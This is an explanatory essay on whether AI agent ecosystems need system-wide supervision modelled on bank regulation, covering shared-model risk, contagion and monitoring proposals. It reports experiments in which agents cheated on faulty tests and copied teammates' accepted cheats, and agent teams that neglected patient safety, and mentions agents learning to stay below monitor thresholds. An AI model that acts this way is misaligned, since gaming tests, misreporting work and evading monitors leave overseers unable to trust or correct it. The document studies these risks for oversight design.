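# Macroprudential supervision for AI agents: the objections and the replies

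## What macroprudential supervision is and what it would mean for AI agents

Macroprudential supervision is the oversight of a financial system as a whole, alongside the oversight of each bank in it. It aims to limit the chance that many firms fail together and damage the wider economy. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel-based bank for central banks, worked out the idea before the 2008 financial crisis. After the crisis, governments wrote it into law and set up new public bodies to carry it out.

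Some researchers and officials now want similar supervision for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, with limited human review. Many agents run by different owners form an agent ecosystem when they interact or depend on the same models, tools and services. The proposed ecosystem-level supervisor would be a body with a mandate to monitor an agent ecosystem as a whole and intervene in it.

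### One bank and the banking system

In microprudential supervision, the older kind, an examiner checks that each firm is sound by itself, with enough capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any) and enough cash to meet withdrawals. In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, Crockett (2000), then head of the BIS, contrasted this with the macroprudential view. He asked an audience of bank supervisors to picture the financial system as a portfolio of securities, with each bank as one security. A microprudential supervisor gives equal and separate weight to every security, while a macroprudential supervisor cares about the loss on the whole portfolio, and therefore about which securities are large and which tend to fall together. On this view the occasional failure of a single bank is not the problem, and Crockett thought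 that trying to prevent all such failures would protect banks too much and weaken market discipline.

Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, describes the two approaches as setting requirements in opposite directions. The microprudential supervisor works from the bottom up, basing each bank's requirements on that bank's own risk and ignoring correlations between banks. The macroprudential supervisor works from the top down, first deciding how large a loss the system can bear and then basing each bank's requirements on how much it adds to the system's total risk.

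Microprudential and macroprudential supervision rest on different views of where risk comes from. The first treats risk as something that happens to banks, while the second treats it as partly created by them. Crockett used a recession as an example. Any single bank is wise to tighten its lending standards, but if all banks tighten at once, the recession deepens and their existing loans go bad faster. A supervisor who looks at one bank at a time has no reason to object, because each bank's decision is prudent. Borio concluded that the soundness of each bank is neither necessary nor sufficient for the soundness of the system.

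The crisis of 2008 made this hard to ignore. Banks had packaged risky American mortgages into complex securities and kept the slices whose risk they modelled worst. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, note that nobody had an overview of the total market for these products, and that their importance became obvious only afterwards. Many firms also depended on the insurer AIG, but even its trading partners could not see most of its exposures, and they rushed to close their positions when it got into difficulty. Supervisors who each watched their own firms were badly placed to see either problem. In 2009 the leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed the macroprudential approach. Five years later Borio (2014), in *Macroprudential frameworks*, still called the measures very much a work in progress.

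### Systemic risk and common exposure

Systemic risk is the risk that a shared shock or a chain of failures brings down the whole system, not just one participant. EU law defines it more narrowly for finance, as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy (quoted in Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*).

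Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, trace systemic risk in finance to five sources. Banks fund assets that are slow to sell with money that customers can withdraw at once. They borrow heavily, which magnifies booms and busts. They owe each other money, so one default can cause others. Some services have so few suppliers that no substitute exists when one stops, as happened when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers. Finally, many participants have a common exposure, meaning that they depend on the same thing and one fault hits all of them at once.

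Common exposure matters most for agents. Crockett held that costly financial crises arise more often from groups of institutions exposed to the same risk than from one bank's failure spreading to the next. For agents, the obvious candidate for such a risk is the foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which developers build their products. Cecchetti and colleagues observe that thousands of companies use models from a very small number of providers. Danielsson and Uthemann expect high start-up costs to keep the number of vendors low, and warn of a monoculture in which everyone's software produces similar conclusions.

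When agents share a model, they can all fail at once, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of an error on any given day. If each agent runs on its own model and the errors are independent, about 10 agents fail on a typical day, with a standard deviation of about 3, and the chance of more than 30 failures in a day is below one in ten million. If all 1,000 agents share one model and the error lies in that model, the average is still 10 failures a day, but no agent fails on 99 days in 100 and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day, which comes to three or four days a year.

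An examiner who tested these agents one by one would find the same 1% error rate in both populations and would pass both or fail both. But when 10 agents fail, their owners can borrow one of the other 990 or have staff do the work by hand for a day. When all 1,000 fail, there are none left to borrow, and there may no longer be enough staff to do the work by hand. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures (an assumption only for illustration), the expected harm is about 90 times larger with the shared model.

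Real populations fall somewhere between these extremes, since two agents on the same model may still have different instructions, tools and data. Let n be the number of agents, p the daily chance of an error, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two agents. The variance of the share of agents that fail on a given day is then

p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding more agents shrinks the second term in the bracket towards zero but does not change the first. Even a small correlation matters. With 1,000 agents, raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 increases the standard deviation from about 3 failures a day to about 32.

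*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) extends this point with a formal model in which neither diversification nor monitoring can remove the system-wide part of agent risk, and only structural measures taken beforehand reduce it. That last conclusion depends on assuming that the disaster is irreversible. A vendor that can withdraw a bad update within the hour faces a milder problem. The 1,000-agent example leaves out contagion, in which one agent's faulty output becomes another's input, so that even agents on separate models can fail together.

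### The bodies and what they can do

Four bodies carry most of the macroprudential work that a proposal for agents might copy, and their powers differ widely.

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury secretary chairs, monitors the American financial system and can place a financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. This is called designation, an official decision that a firm or activity is systemically important and so faces stricter rules. The Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) describes the procedure. The G20 set up the international Financial Stability Board after 2008 to watch for risks that cross borders (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The Board can recommend standards to its members but cannot bind them. The European Systemic Risk Board can issue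 warnings and recommendations, and the authorities that receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they have not. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has the most direct powers of the four over ordinary banks. It sets one of the capital requirements for UK banks and can order the country's financial regulators to use certain tools, such as limits on mortgage lending.

"Supervisor" can therefore mean anything from an adviser to a body that gives orders, and a proposal for agents has to say which it means. It also has to choose between supervising firms and supervising activities. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) explains that, under the American Council's 2019 guidance, the Council would designate a company only if rules for the risky activity could not deal with the problem and the expected benefits justified the costs. The 2023 guidance stopped putting activities first.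 The U.S. Treasury announced that the Council voted unanimously in March 2026 to propose putting them first again. For agents, the choice is between writing rules for, say, all automated payments and singling out the few companies whose models make the payments.

### The tools and their counterparts

The macroprudential toolkit consists largely of limits on what banks hold and owe. Capital buffers require banks to hold extra capital to absorb losses. The countercyclical buffer rises in booms so that banks can draw on it in a slump, and another buffer applies only to the most important banks. Liquidity buffers require banks to hold assets they can sell quickly when customers want their money back. In a stress test, the supervisor sets a severe scenario and assesses whether a firm, or the system, would survive it. Designation places the most important firms under stricter rules. Through exposure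 reporting, the supervisor learns who owes what to whom. Trading halts, or circuit breakers, stop a market automatically when a price moves past a set threshold.

Capital has the least obvious counterpart for AI agents. The literal version would require an owner to post a bond or buy insurance in proportion to the damage its agents could do. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which translates six mechanisms of the post-crisis banking standards into AI terms, instead makes the buffer out of safety work, so that a riskier system needs more testing, more independent audits and tighter isolation. The scheme covers systems that AI laboratories run internally rather than an ecosystem of agents with many owners, but the translation could serve for both. Mehta concedes that it has a weakness, because an auditor can check a bank's capital on its balance sheet but no comparable accounts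 exist for what an AI system can do.

The other tools carry over more easily. A liquidity buffer for agents would be spare capacity, such as a second model from another vendor or staff who can take over by hand. A stress test might check which deliveries, payments and hospital bookings would still go through if the most widely used model returned corrupted output for six hours. Supervisors could designate a model vendor, or an identity or payment service that most agents use, as systemically important. A circuit breaker would slow or stop agents' transactions when their number or value crossed a threshold.

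Exposure reporting would become a register of which agents run on which models, tools and cloud services, and most of the other measures depend on it. A supervisor cannot design the six-hour test, for example, without knowing which model is most widely used and who relies on it. That knowledge is scattered, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which developers do not know how customers will use their models, customers do not know the models' flaws, and commercial secrecy stops each from learning what the other knows.

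When buffers fail in the financial system, a central bank can lend freely to stop a panic. Mehta points out that nobody can do the equivalent once a faulty AI system has spread, so the measures taken in advance matter more.

### Banks that use AI, and agents everywhere else

Macroprudential supervision for AI agents is different from financial regulators' existing oversight of how banks use AI. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) lists what regulators expect of a firm, including records of a model's training data, design and decision logic. Regulators also argue about how strict to be. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported a July speech by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, under a headline calling for a lighter touch on low-risk uses.

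Some of this attention is macroprudential. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that trading models could move as a herd and disrupt markets, and that a bank may be unable to tell whether a customer authorised an agent trying to act in an account. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Fed's latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, has told financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits many firms at once through shared technology.

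All of these officials are concerned with what AI might do to finance, and their authority is also limited to finance. Cecchetti and colleagues state that regulating AI providers is beyond the scope of the EU's macroprudential authorities, because the providers are not financial institutions and most are based outside the EU. A financial supervisor can ask a bank how it would cope if its model failed, but has no reason to ask the same of a freight company, a hospital or a law firm, even if all three use the same model as the bank. An ecosystem-level supervisor, which is still only a proposal, would ask all of them.

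The EU's AI Act imposes duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", but it presumes that a model belongs in this class when its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which is a fact about one model. Hacker and colleagues object that research on systemic risk in finance studies interactions, and that a smaller system deep inside critical infrastructure could be more dangerous. By the test of whether it addresses interactions, the Act is closer to microprudential supervision.

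The proposal for an ecosystem-level supervisor faces four main objections. Financial supervisors who oversee the whole system have a poor record of foreseeing crises, and a supervisor of agents may do no better. A supervisor that depends on a few powerful companies for information and staff may end up serving them (regulatory capture). Agent markets may be too young for rules, so early requirements would lock in designs that nobody yet knows to be good. The cost of compliance may favour established firms over the new entrants that would make the ecosystem more varied. The main reply is that agents are easier to observe than banks, because their owners can build them to record their actions in a form a supervisor can measure, trace and replay.

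## The case for a supervisor of the whole agent ecosystem

Companies that deploy AI agents do not bear all the risk they create. A company that builds its agent on the most popular model gets a cheap, well-tested product, but it also makes the next failure of that model slightly larger, and part of the extra damage falls on others. Economists call this an externality, and it is the starting point of the case for an ecosystem-level supervisor.

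Suppose again that 1,000 agents run on one model and, for illustration, that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so n simultaneous failures cost n² euros. The owners share the cost equally. If 999 agents use the model and all fail together, the cost is €998,001. With one more agent, it is €1,000,000. The new owner adds €1,999 to the total but pays only €1,000 of it. The other 999 owners each pay one euro more, which is too little for any of them to object to. If some of the harm falls on customers or the public, the new owner pays an even smaller share.

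Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, find a similar gap for attacks that spread from agent to agent. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, though they write in their own names. In their model, owners left to themselves spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with how far a compromise could spread. Competition can increase the shortfall. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that rigorous safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive to run, so safer agents may lose business to agents without those checks.

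Even an owner who wanted to pay for its share of the risk would not know how large that share was. A hospital can find out which model its own booking agent uses, but not which models its suppliers' agents use. Mehta describes the same problem among AI laboratories. If one jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) works against several laboratories' systems in the same month, each laboratory records a single incident, and only a body that receives all the reports can recognise the pattern.

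### Why more agents do not dilute a shared fault

A large ecosystem of agents can still be unsafe. Nagaraj and Lee prove that the mistakes of many agents average out when the agents make them independently, but not when the mistakes come from a fault in a model the agents share.

In a simple version of their model, the harm that agent k does in one episode of work is

L_k = J + ξ_k.

Here ξ_k is the agent's own random harm, which has mean μ and is independent of the other agents' harms. J is a shock shared by every agent, such as a bad model update, and equals M with probability p and zero otherwise. Averaging over a large population brings the individual terms close to μ but leaves J unchanged.

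To measure the danger, Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst cases, for example the worst 5% of episodes. Let τ be the share of episodes left out, here 95%. If the shock is rare enough to fit inside the worst cases (p no larger than 1 − τ), then as the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the harm per agent approaches

Mp/(1 − τ) + μ.

The ordinary average is Mp + μ. The difference between the two, Mpτ/(1 − τ), does not depend on the number of agents, so adding agents cannot reduce it. It is zero only if the shared shock never happens.

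Suppose the shock does 1 unit of harm and strikes in 3% of episodes, while the agents' own mistakes average 0.15. Average harm across all episodes is then 0.18. Three-fifths of the worst 5% of episodes contain the shock, so average harm in that worst 5% is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, about four times the overall average. When Nagaraj and Lee simulated populations of up to 2,048 agents, the average for the worst 5% settled at 0.752. Credit analysts have long known that, similarly, a bank cannot escape a recession by lending to more borrowers.

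The obvious remedy is to run agents on different models, which removes this shock but may not be enough once agents respond to each other. If every agent passes on half of its peers' average harm, the expected shortfall doubles. Nagaraj and Lee also show that if agents defer to each other more when conditions are bad, a shared risk appears even among agents whose models have nothing in common. They call this increased deference a conjecture, and the nearest evidence is fairly reassuring. In a herding experiment they cite (Hansen and Lee, 2025), language models followed their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people. But nobody has yet repeated the experiment under stress.

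A fault in one agent can also spread to others that do not share its model. Let c be the average number of agents to which an agent has a technical link, such as a shared password or tool, and let q be the chance that a compromise crosses a link. Their product, β = cq, is roughly the number of further agents that each compromised agent infects. Below β = 1, an outbreak dies out after a few agents. Above it, an outbreak can take over a share S of the whole population, where S solves

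S = 1 − e^(−βS).

The potential size of an outbreak rises abruptly once β passes the threshold of 1. With ten links per agent and an 8% chance of transmission, β is 0.8 and outbreaks stay small. If the chance rises to 12%, β is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of all agents. At β = 2, it can reach 80%.

An owner can count its own agents' links, but the threshold depends on the average across all owners, which none of them can observe. Technical links are also only part of it. A compromised agent can simply ask another agent to do something harmful and supply a plausible reason. If technical links contribute 0.8 to the ratio and such requests contribute 0.4, the total is 1.2, even though a security audit of the technical links would have found nothing wrong. (This assumes that an agent persuaded in this way goes on to spread the compromise by both routes.)

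The remedy in the model is to divide the population into isolated blocks. With β = 2 and sixteen equal blocks, an outbreak that starts in one place reaches at most 5% of agents instead of 80%, although this does not stop an attacker who can start an outbreak in every block. Nagaraj and Lee call this a macroprudential lever. It is hard to see who other than a supervisor of the whole ecosystem could use it, since no owner has authority over the links between other owners' agents.

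Nagaraj and Lee stress that all their numbers are illustrative, chosen to make the structure easy to follow, and they regard estimating the real values as an unsolved problem. The probability of the shared shock matters most and is the hardest to estimate, because an operator may have seen only one population-wide failure, or none. The exact threshold also depends on their assumption that links form at random. Their results therefore give a supervisor a reason to limit dependence on any one AI model, but no figure for the limit. Because monitoring does not lower the shared risk in their model, the results support creating a supervisor with power over concentration but give little support to one that only collects data.

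### Experiments on groups of agents

Two experimental papers from November 2026 tested whether agents in groups really do behave differently from agents alone.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that every correct solution failed, and the instructions forbade tricks to pass it. An agent could submit correct code and fail, stop and report the fault, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of which ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

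In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, and an examiner who tested them one at a time would have reported that rate. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's earlier submissions, which software marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

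Some agents also cheated without any example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team members who had an empty record and didn't see the sentence, 4 of 68 did.

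Catching a cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that next saw the code still cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record stated that an audit had reversed an acceptance. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before acceptance than after it. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% if the software had already accepted it. This suggests that speed matters as much as detection when designing supervision.

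Vaid's largest experiment comes closest to an ecosystem. It used networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds without warnings, but was 12% when honest agents gave warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, nobody cheated. In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, the chance of transmission was substantial for one task and apparently zero for another, with the same model and the same kind of network, so a supervisor could not rely on measuring it once.

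The model also mattered, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which its record contained an accepted cheat. Agents that all ran that model would have shared an exposure and, for this fault at least, a protection.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked at neglect instead of cheating. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program can do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to prioritize. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis,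 so catching 95% of them costs at least $1,445 per patient on average.

Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and between 1 and 5 points with two weaker models. But on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to keep out misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An owner could not have predicted either result by testing a single agent, or predicted the result on one task from the result on the other.

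Srinivasan and colleagues then had another model read the transcripts to find out why. Each programmer on a team worked on an assigned module, and teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they found fewer of the missed cases. They were also less likely to fix the ones they found. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but on the recommender they consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, after experiments in which bystanders failed to help because others were present. Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was appointing one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and having the manager write a safety specification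 for the whole system.

The safety lead resembles a small ecosystem-level supervisor only up to a point, because one experimenter set up each of these teams and could repair it. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and Srinivasan and colleagues recommend a safety lead. Any company can do both for its own agents now, without a regulator, and it has good reason to, since it bears most of the harm from a bad program. The proponents' argument starts with agents that have different owners, because nobody could appoint a lead for all of them, but neither paper tested that situation.

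The experiments were also narrow in other ways. Vaid used only programming problems with a faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic's models and mostly tasks whose goals were impossible to reconcile. They also treated the single agent's choice as the right one, although a hospital short of money might disagree. Still, both papers found large failures that tests of individual agents missed, and the case for macroprudential supervision depends on such failures.

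### Three proposals

Tomašev and colleagues offer the most ambitious design. They worry that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to perform any task that humans routinely can, may first appear in a network of agents that each lack it individually. No laboratory could then test the system before its release. They propose four layers of protection, hoping that the layers will not all fail for the same reason.

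The proposal's main focus is market design, the layer that sets the terms on which agents deal with each other. Agents would trade inside a sandbox, a closed environment in which someone defines and monitors every connection to the outside world. To enter, an agent would need a cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner. Before a high-stakes task, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent check found malice or negligence. It would also pay for harm to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes the database worse for everyone. Such a fee is the standard economic remedy for an externality, a tax equal to the harm.

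Baseline agent safety is microprudential because it covers the individual agent, which would need certified resistance to attack and a reliable way for authorised people to stop it. Regulatory mechanisms add legal controls from outside, through liability, insurance, technical standards, limits on how much power one group of agents may gather, and agreements between countries.

Most of the supervisor's work would be in the remaining layer, monitoring and oversight. Automated tools would track transactions and dependencies to find the agents and services that many others rely on, where computing power is concentrating, and possible routes for collusion. Human overseers, independent of the market's participants, would have authority to investigate and intervene. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact alarm thresholds secret and change them over time, because capable agents would otherwise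 learn to stay just below them.

Circuit breakers would connect this monitoring to action. A sudden rise in the number of transactions between agents could trigger one, as could a group of agents seizing an unusual share of resources, or an unusual rate of new tools appearing in the network. The response would come in steps:

- At the mildest level, the system would raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for particular agents or for one part of the market.
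- At the most severe, it would pause all non-essential agent activity everywhere.
- After a halt, the system would pass the anomaly on for analysis, and activity would resume only once overseers had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

Much of the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues depends on agents doing business in a market that somebody built and can close. They say they have a future network in mind and many of the measures are not yet fully developed. They also acknowledge that the central infrastructure would be worth capturing. An agent that sends e-mail, browses and pays over the open internet does not pass through any point where someone could charge it a fee or stop it. The proposal is much better read as a specification for marketplaces that do not exist yet than as a plan for agents already at work.

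Mehta's early-warning and response system, published in July 2026, is closer to existing institutions and has a reporting layer and a buffer layer. In the reporting layer, laboratories' own evaluators, outside testers and independent researchers would send structured reports to a government coordinator. The reports would cover dangerous capabilities, signs that a system is escaping control, security breaches, and hidden or unstable behaviour. To make sure findings are acted on, the coordinator would rank the reports by severity and pass each to a standing expert group, for example on cyber attacks or biological risks. The group would already have agreed on a response, such as isolating a network or withdrawing a system's access to tools.

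The buffer layer decides how much protection each system needs. The main measure, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a faulty system could do:

C × A × R,

where C is the computing power that went into training the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, the last two on a scale from 0 to 1. A second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to break the system, with less weight for testers who are not independent or have limited access. A third scores how consistently the system keeps to its safety rules under pressure.

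Mehta works through an invented example. A laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it internally as a research agent. The best estimates of autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15, which give a score of about 3.2 × 10^25. Because the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, the coordinator uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25, which raises the score to 6.4 × 10^25. Partial disclosure therefore puts the agent in the strictest tier, which the best estimates would not have done. That tier requires 1,000 hours of testing. The laboratory did 1,680, but they count as only 588 because its own staff did most of them. The agent also falls short on consistency. It loses permission to write to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, and the laboratory may not give it more users or tools in the meantime.

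Beyond supervising each system individually, the coordinator would have two macroprudential tasks. The first would be to track an early-warning indicator that Mehta calls the Capability Surge Index, which combines the growth rate of the most important laboratories' total score with capability test results. When the index rose, the coordinator would have to say publicly whether requirements should tighten for everyone, but it would keep the final decision, as bank supervisors do when credit grows unusually fast. The second would be to look for correlated failures, with an alert if the same type of jailbreak worked at two or more laboratories within one reporting period.

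The search for correlated failures would transfer most easily to an ecosystem of agents. Mehta would check for overlap in areas including base models, cloud providers, third-party tools and the software frameworks that turn models into agents, which agent owners share just as laboratories do. But all the thresholds are placeholders, and the measurements of interconnection do not exist yet. Mehta notes that banking needed decades of reporting before supervisors could make comparable measurements. The two American agencies that Mehta suggests as hosts cannot demand reports, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot.

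Philipp Paech, a professor of financial law at the London School of Economics (LSE), focuses less on indicators than on what a supervisor needs before it can use them. In *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 OECD working paper, Paech and Cohen ask what regulators of digital markets can learn from finance. They draw on eighteen case studies, by LSE's count in *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026), from the 2008 crisis and the later growth of digital finance. Three of their lessons are directly relevant to agents.

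Regulators have to set up ways to monitor a risk before they need them. Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, a summary of the working paper, recalls that before 2008 regulators could see almost none of some $60 trillion of bank-like business. Markets such as derivatives became visible to them only after the crisis, when reporting duties were introduced. For agents, the equivalent would be to start the register of shared models and tools now, while it would still have few entries.

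Regulators also need authority to act on a forecast, before anyone has suffered harm. Paech argues that delay always has consequences, because business practices become entrenched around whatever the rules leave open. His example is the EU's decision to exempt AI systems deployed before its new deadlines, so that a longer delay leaves more systems outside the rules. He would also base rules on what an activity does rather than on its legal label, so a payment by an agent would face the same rules whether a bank or a retailer runs the agent.

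The last lesson is to prepare an emergency plan in advance. Paech contrasts the improvised handling of the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, for which the authorities had procedures ready. To avoid disputes over jurisdiction during an emergency, a plan for agents would have to settle who may order a vendor to withdraw a faulty update, who tells the customers, and which services must keep running in the meantime.

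Paech writes about AI and digital platforms in general, and he acknowledges that applying macroprudential supervision to them would be hard. After 2008, financial supervisors could agree that they wanted stability, but governments disagree about what digital regulation is for. He also warns that this supervision would require new legal mandates, data systems and skilled staff, probably more than the reforms after 2008 did.

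### Support from financial officials

Financial authorities have accepted much of this diagnosis for their own sector. According to Paech, the Financial Stability Board and the OECD have surveyed regulators in dozens of jurisdictions and named AI as a possible new channel for systemic risk. Their reasons are close to the proponents' and include dependence on a few suppliers and the opacity of the models. Michael Barr used the same reasoning when he warned about herding by trading models.

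These statements make it more credible that a common exposure to AI can be a systemic risk, since they come from people whose job is to look for such risks. But they concern only finance. Proponents have to make the case for agents elsewhere themselves, and they still lack the evidence they need most, about how agents with many different owners fail together.

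## The case against copying bank supervision, and what critics would do instead

Bank supervision relies mainly on capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses first. Some researchers accept that AI agents can fail together but doubt that banking rules would fit them, because nothing an agent's owner could set aside would work like capital. Others would leave supervising agents to existing regulators, courts, insurers or private bodies.

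### Why agents have nothing like capital

Nagaraj and Lee, whose model supplied much of the case for an ecosystem-level supervisor, also give the most careful account of this problem. They start from the formula that banks use for the expected loss on a loan:

EL = PD × LGD × EAD.

PD is the probability that the borrower defaults, LGD is the share of the debt that the bank then loses, and EAD is the amount owed at that point. A €1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss in default has an expected loss of €8,000, which the bank recovers through the interest it charges. Capital covers losses beyond that, and the international Basel rules aim to set it high enough that losses exceed it in only one year in a thousand.

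One equation from the theory of risk measurement expresses what capital does:

ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m.

Here X is the bank's financial position, ρ(X) is the capital it still needs to be safe enough, and m is an amount of cash. If the owners add €1 million, the bank needs €1 million less, whatever the source of its losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the equation depends on three features of financial losses, and that harm from agents can lack all three.

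A bank can hold one reserve against both bad loans and bad trades because it measures both losses in euros. An agent that handles customer accounts might leak a password, pay the wrong person and break a consumer-protection rule in a single session. There is no agreed way to convert these harms into a common unit, and choosing a conversion only hides a value judgement inside a number. Nagaraj and Lee would keep a separate figure for each kind of harm and look for the combinations of safeguards that make all the figures acceptable.

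Capital also adds up. Each euro covers a euro of any loss, so a second €500,000 would cover as much as the first. The safeguards that limit an agent's harm, such as human review, narrow permissions, an off switch and the ability to undo actions, don't add up this way, because how much one saves can depend on which others are in place. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistaken payments a year of €10,000 each. Reviewers who stop 60% of them save €600,000. A recall procedure that recovers half of whatever gets through would save €500,000 without the reviewers, but only €200,000 with them.

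Most importantly, money can make up for a financial loss. Suppose a bank with €15 million of capital loses €10 million on a trade. Its depositors lose nothing, and later profits can rebuild the capital. Suppose instead that a hospital's agent sends 200,000 patients' records to a stranger's server. The hospital may also have €15 million in reserve to spend on lawyers, fines and compensation, but the stranger will still have the patients' diagnoses.

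Nagaraj and Lee conclude that when an agent's worst-case irreversible harm is above the acceptable limit, only prevention works, which means making the agent unable to take the action. In their model, no amount of spending on detection or on undoing actions will bring the harm below the limit. The proof assumes that review cannot catch an irreversible action before it happens. That assumption would not hold in a hospital where an employee approves every export of records, though the approvals would slow the agent down.

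The no-capital argument is easy to overstate. Courts put a price on irreversible harm when they award damages for injuries, and life insurers pay out for deaths. Bank capital makes sure that creditors get paid, but it doesn't undo bad loans. A bond posted by an agent's owner could likewise make sure that patients are paid what they are owed, while giving the owner a reason to be careful. But a supervisor could not use the size of the bond to measure how safe the agent is, which is roughly how bank supervisors use capital.

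Past losses are also a worse guide to future losses for agents than for loans. Borrowers default together mainly because of the economy, whereas the worst agent failures come from attackers who study the defences against them. A successful attack simultaneously makes a harmful action more likely, harder to undo and wider in its reach. In a simulation with invented figures, Nagaraj and Lee found that expected harm was 2.1 times the product of these three factors' averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of episodes but triggered 98% of the worst 1% of episodes.

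### Accounts, prices, speed and goals

Mehta, who built a proposal on the Basel rules, lists several more places where the analogy fails. One is that there are no accounts for an auditor to check. In Mehta's worked example, replacing the best estimates of autonomy and reach with cautious ones doubled the system's risk score, with no accounts to show which score was right.

Even with proper accounts, banks have lowered their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions for their internal risk models. The Basel Committee responded by setting a floor on risk-weighted assets, the figure on which a bank's capital requirement depends. A bank's own calculation cannot go below 72.5% of the standard method's result. Mehta proposes a similar defence, with published tables for scoring autonomy and reach. Each laboratory would disclose both its own score and the standard one, so that outsiders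 could see any gap.

Bank supervisors can also use market prices, because a bank's lenders and trading partners constantly reprice its risk. Mehta notes that no such price exists for the risk an AI laboratory creates. A laboratory's share price would not be a substitute, since it reflects harm to other people only to the extent that investors expect the laboratory to pay for it.

The timescales are also shorter. Credit booms build up over years, and supervisors usually give banks up to twelve months' notice before raising the countercyclical buffer. Mehta puts AI capability cycles at weeks to quarters. The proposal therefore measures trends over similarly short periods and lets the coordinator tighten controls at once when a model crosses a pre-announced threshold on a dangerous-capability test. This avoids delay but leaves officials less time to think.

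Mehta also states the harshest conclusion a reviewer could draw: ratios and tiers would bring "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make them work, and so give false assurance. Mehta's answer is to treat the scores as still needing calibration and to test in pilot exercises whether they work. That is a reasonable plan for a pilot, but it would be a poor defence of a supervisor that was already using the scores to restrict companies.

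Bank supervisors also benefited from a shared goal, stability. Paech, of the LSE, says digital regulators lack one because of political conflicts over privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, which no technical standard can settle. A full record of agents' messages would help a supervisor trace a spreading fault, but it would also expose users' private business. Paech and Cohen add that digital companies are harder to supervise than banks because they operate across sectors and use opaque algorithms.

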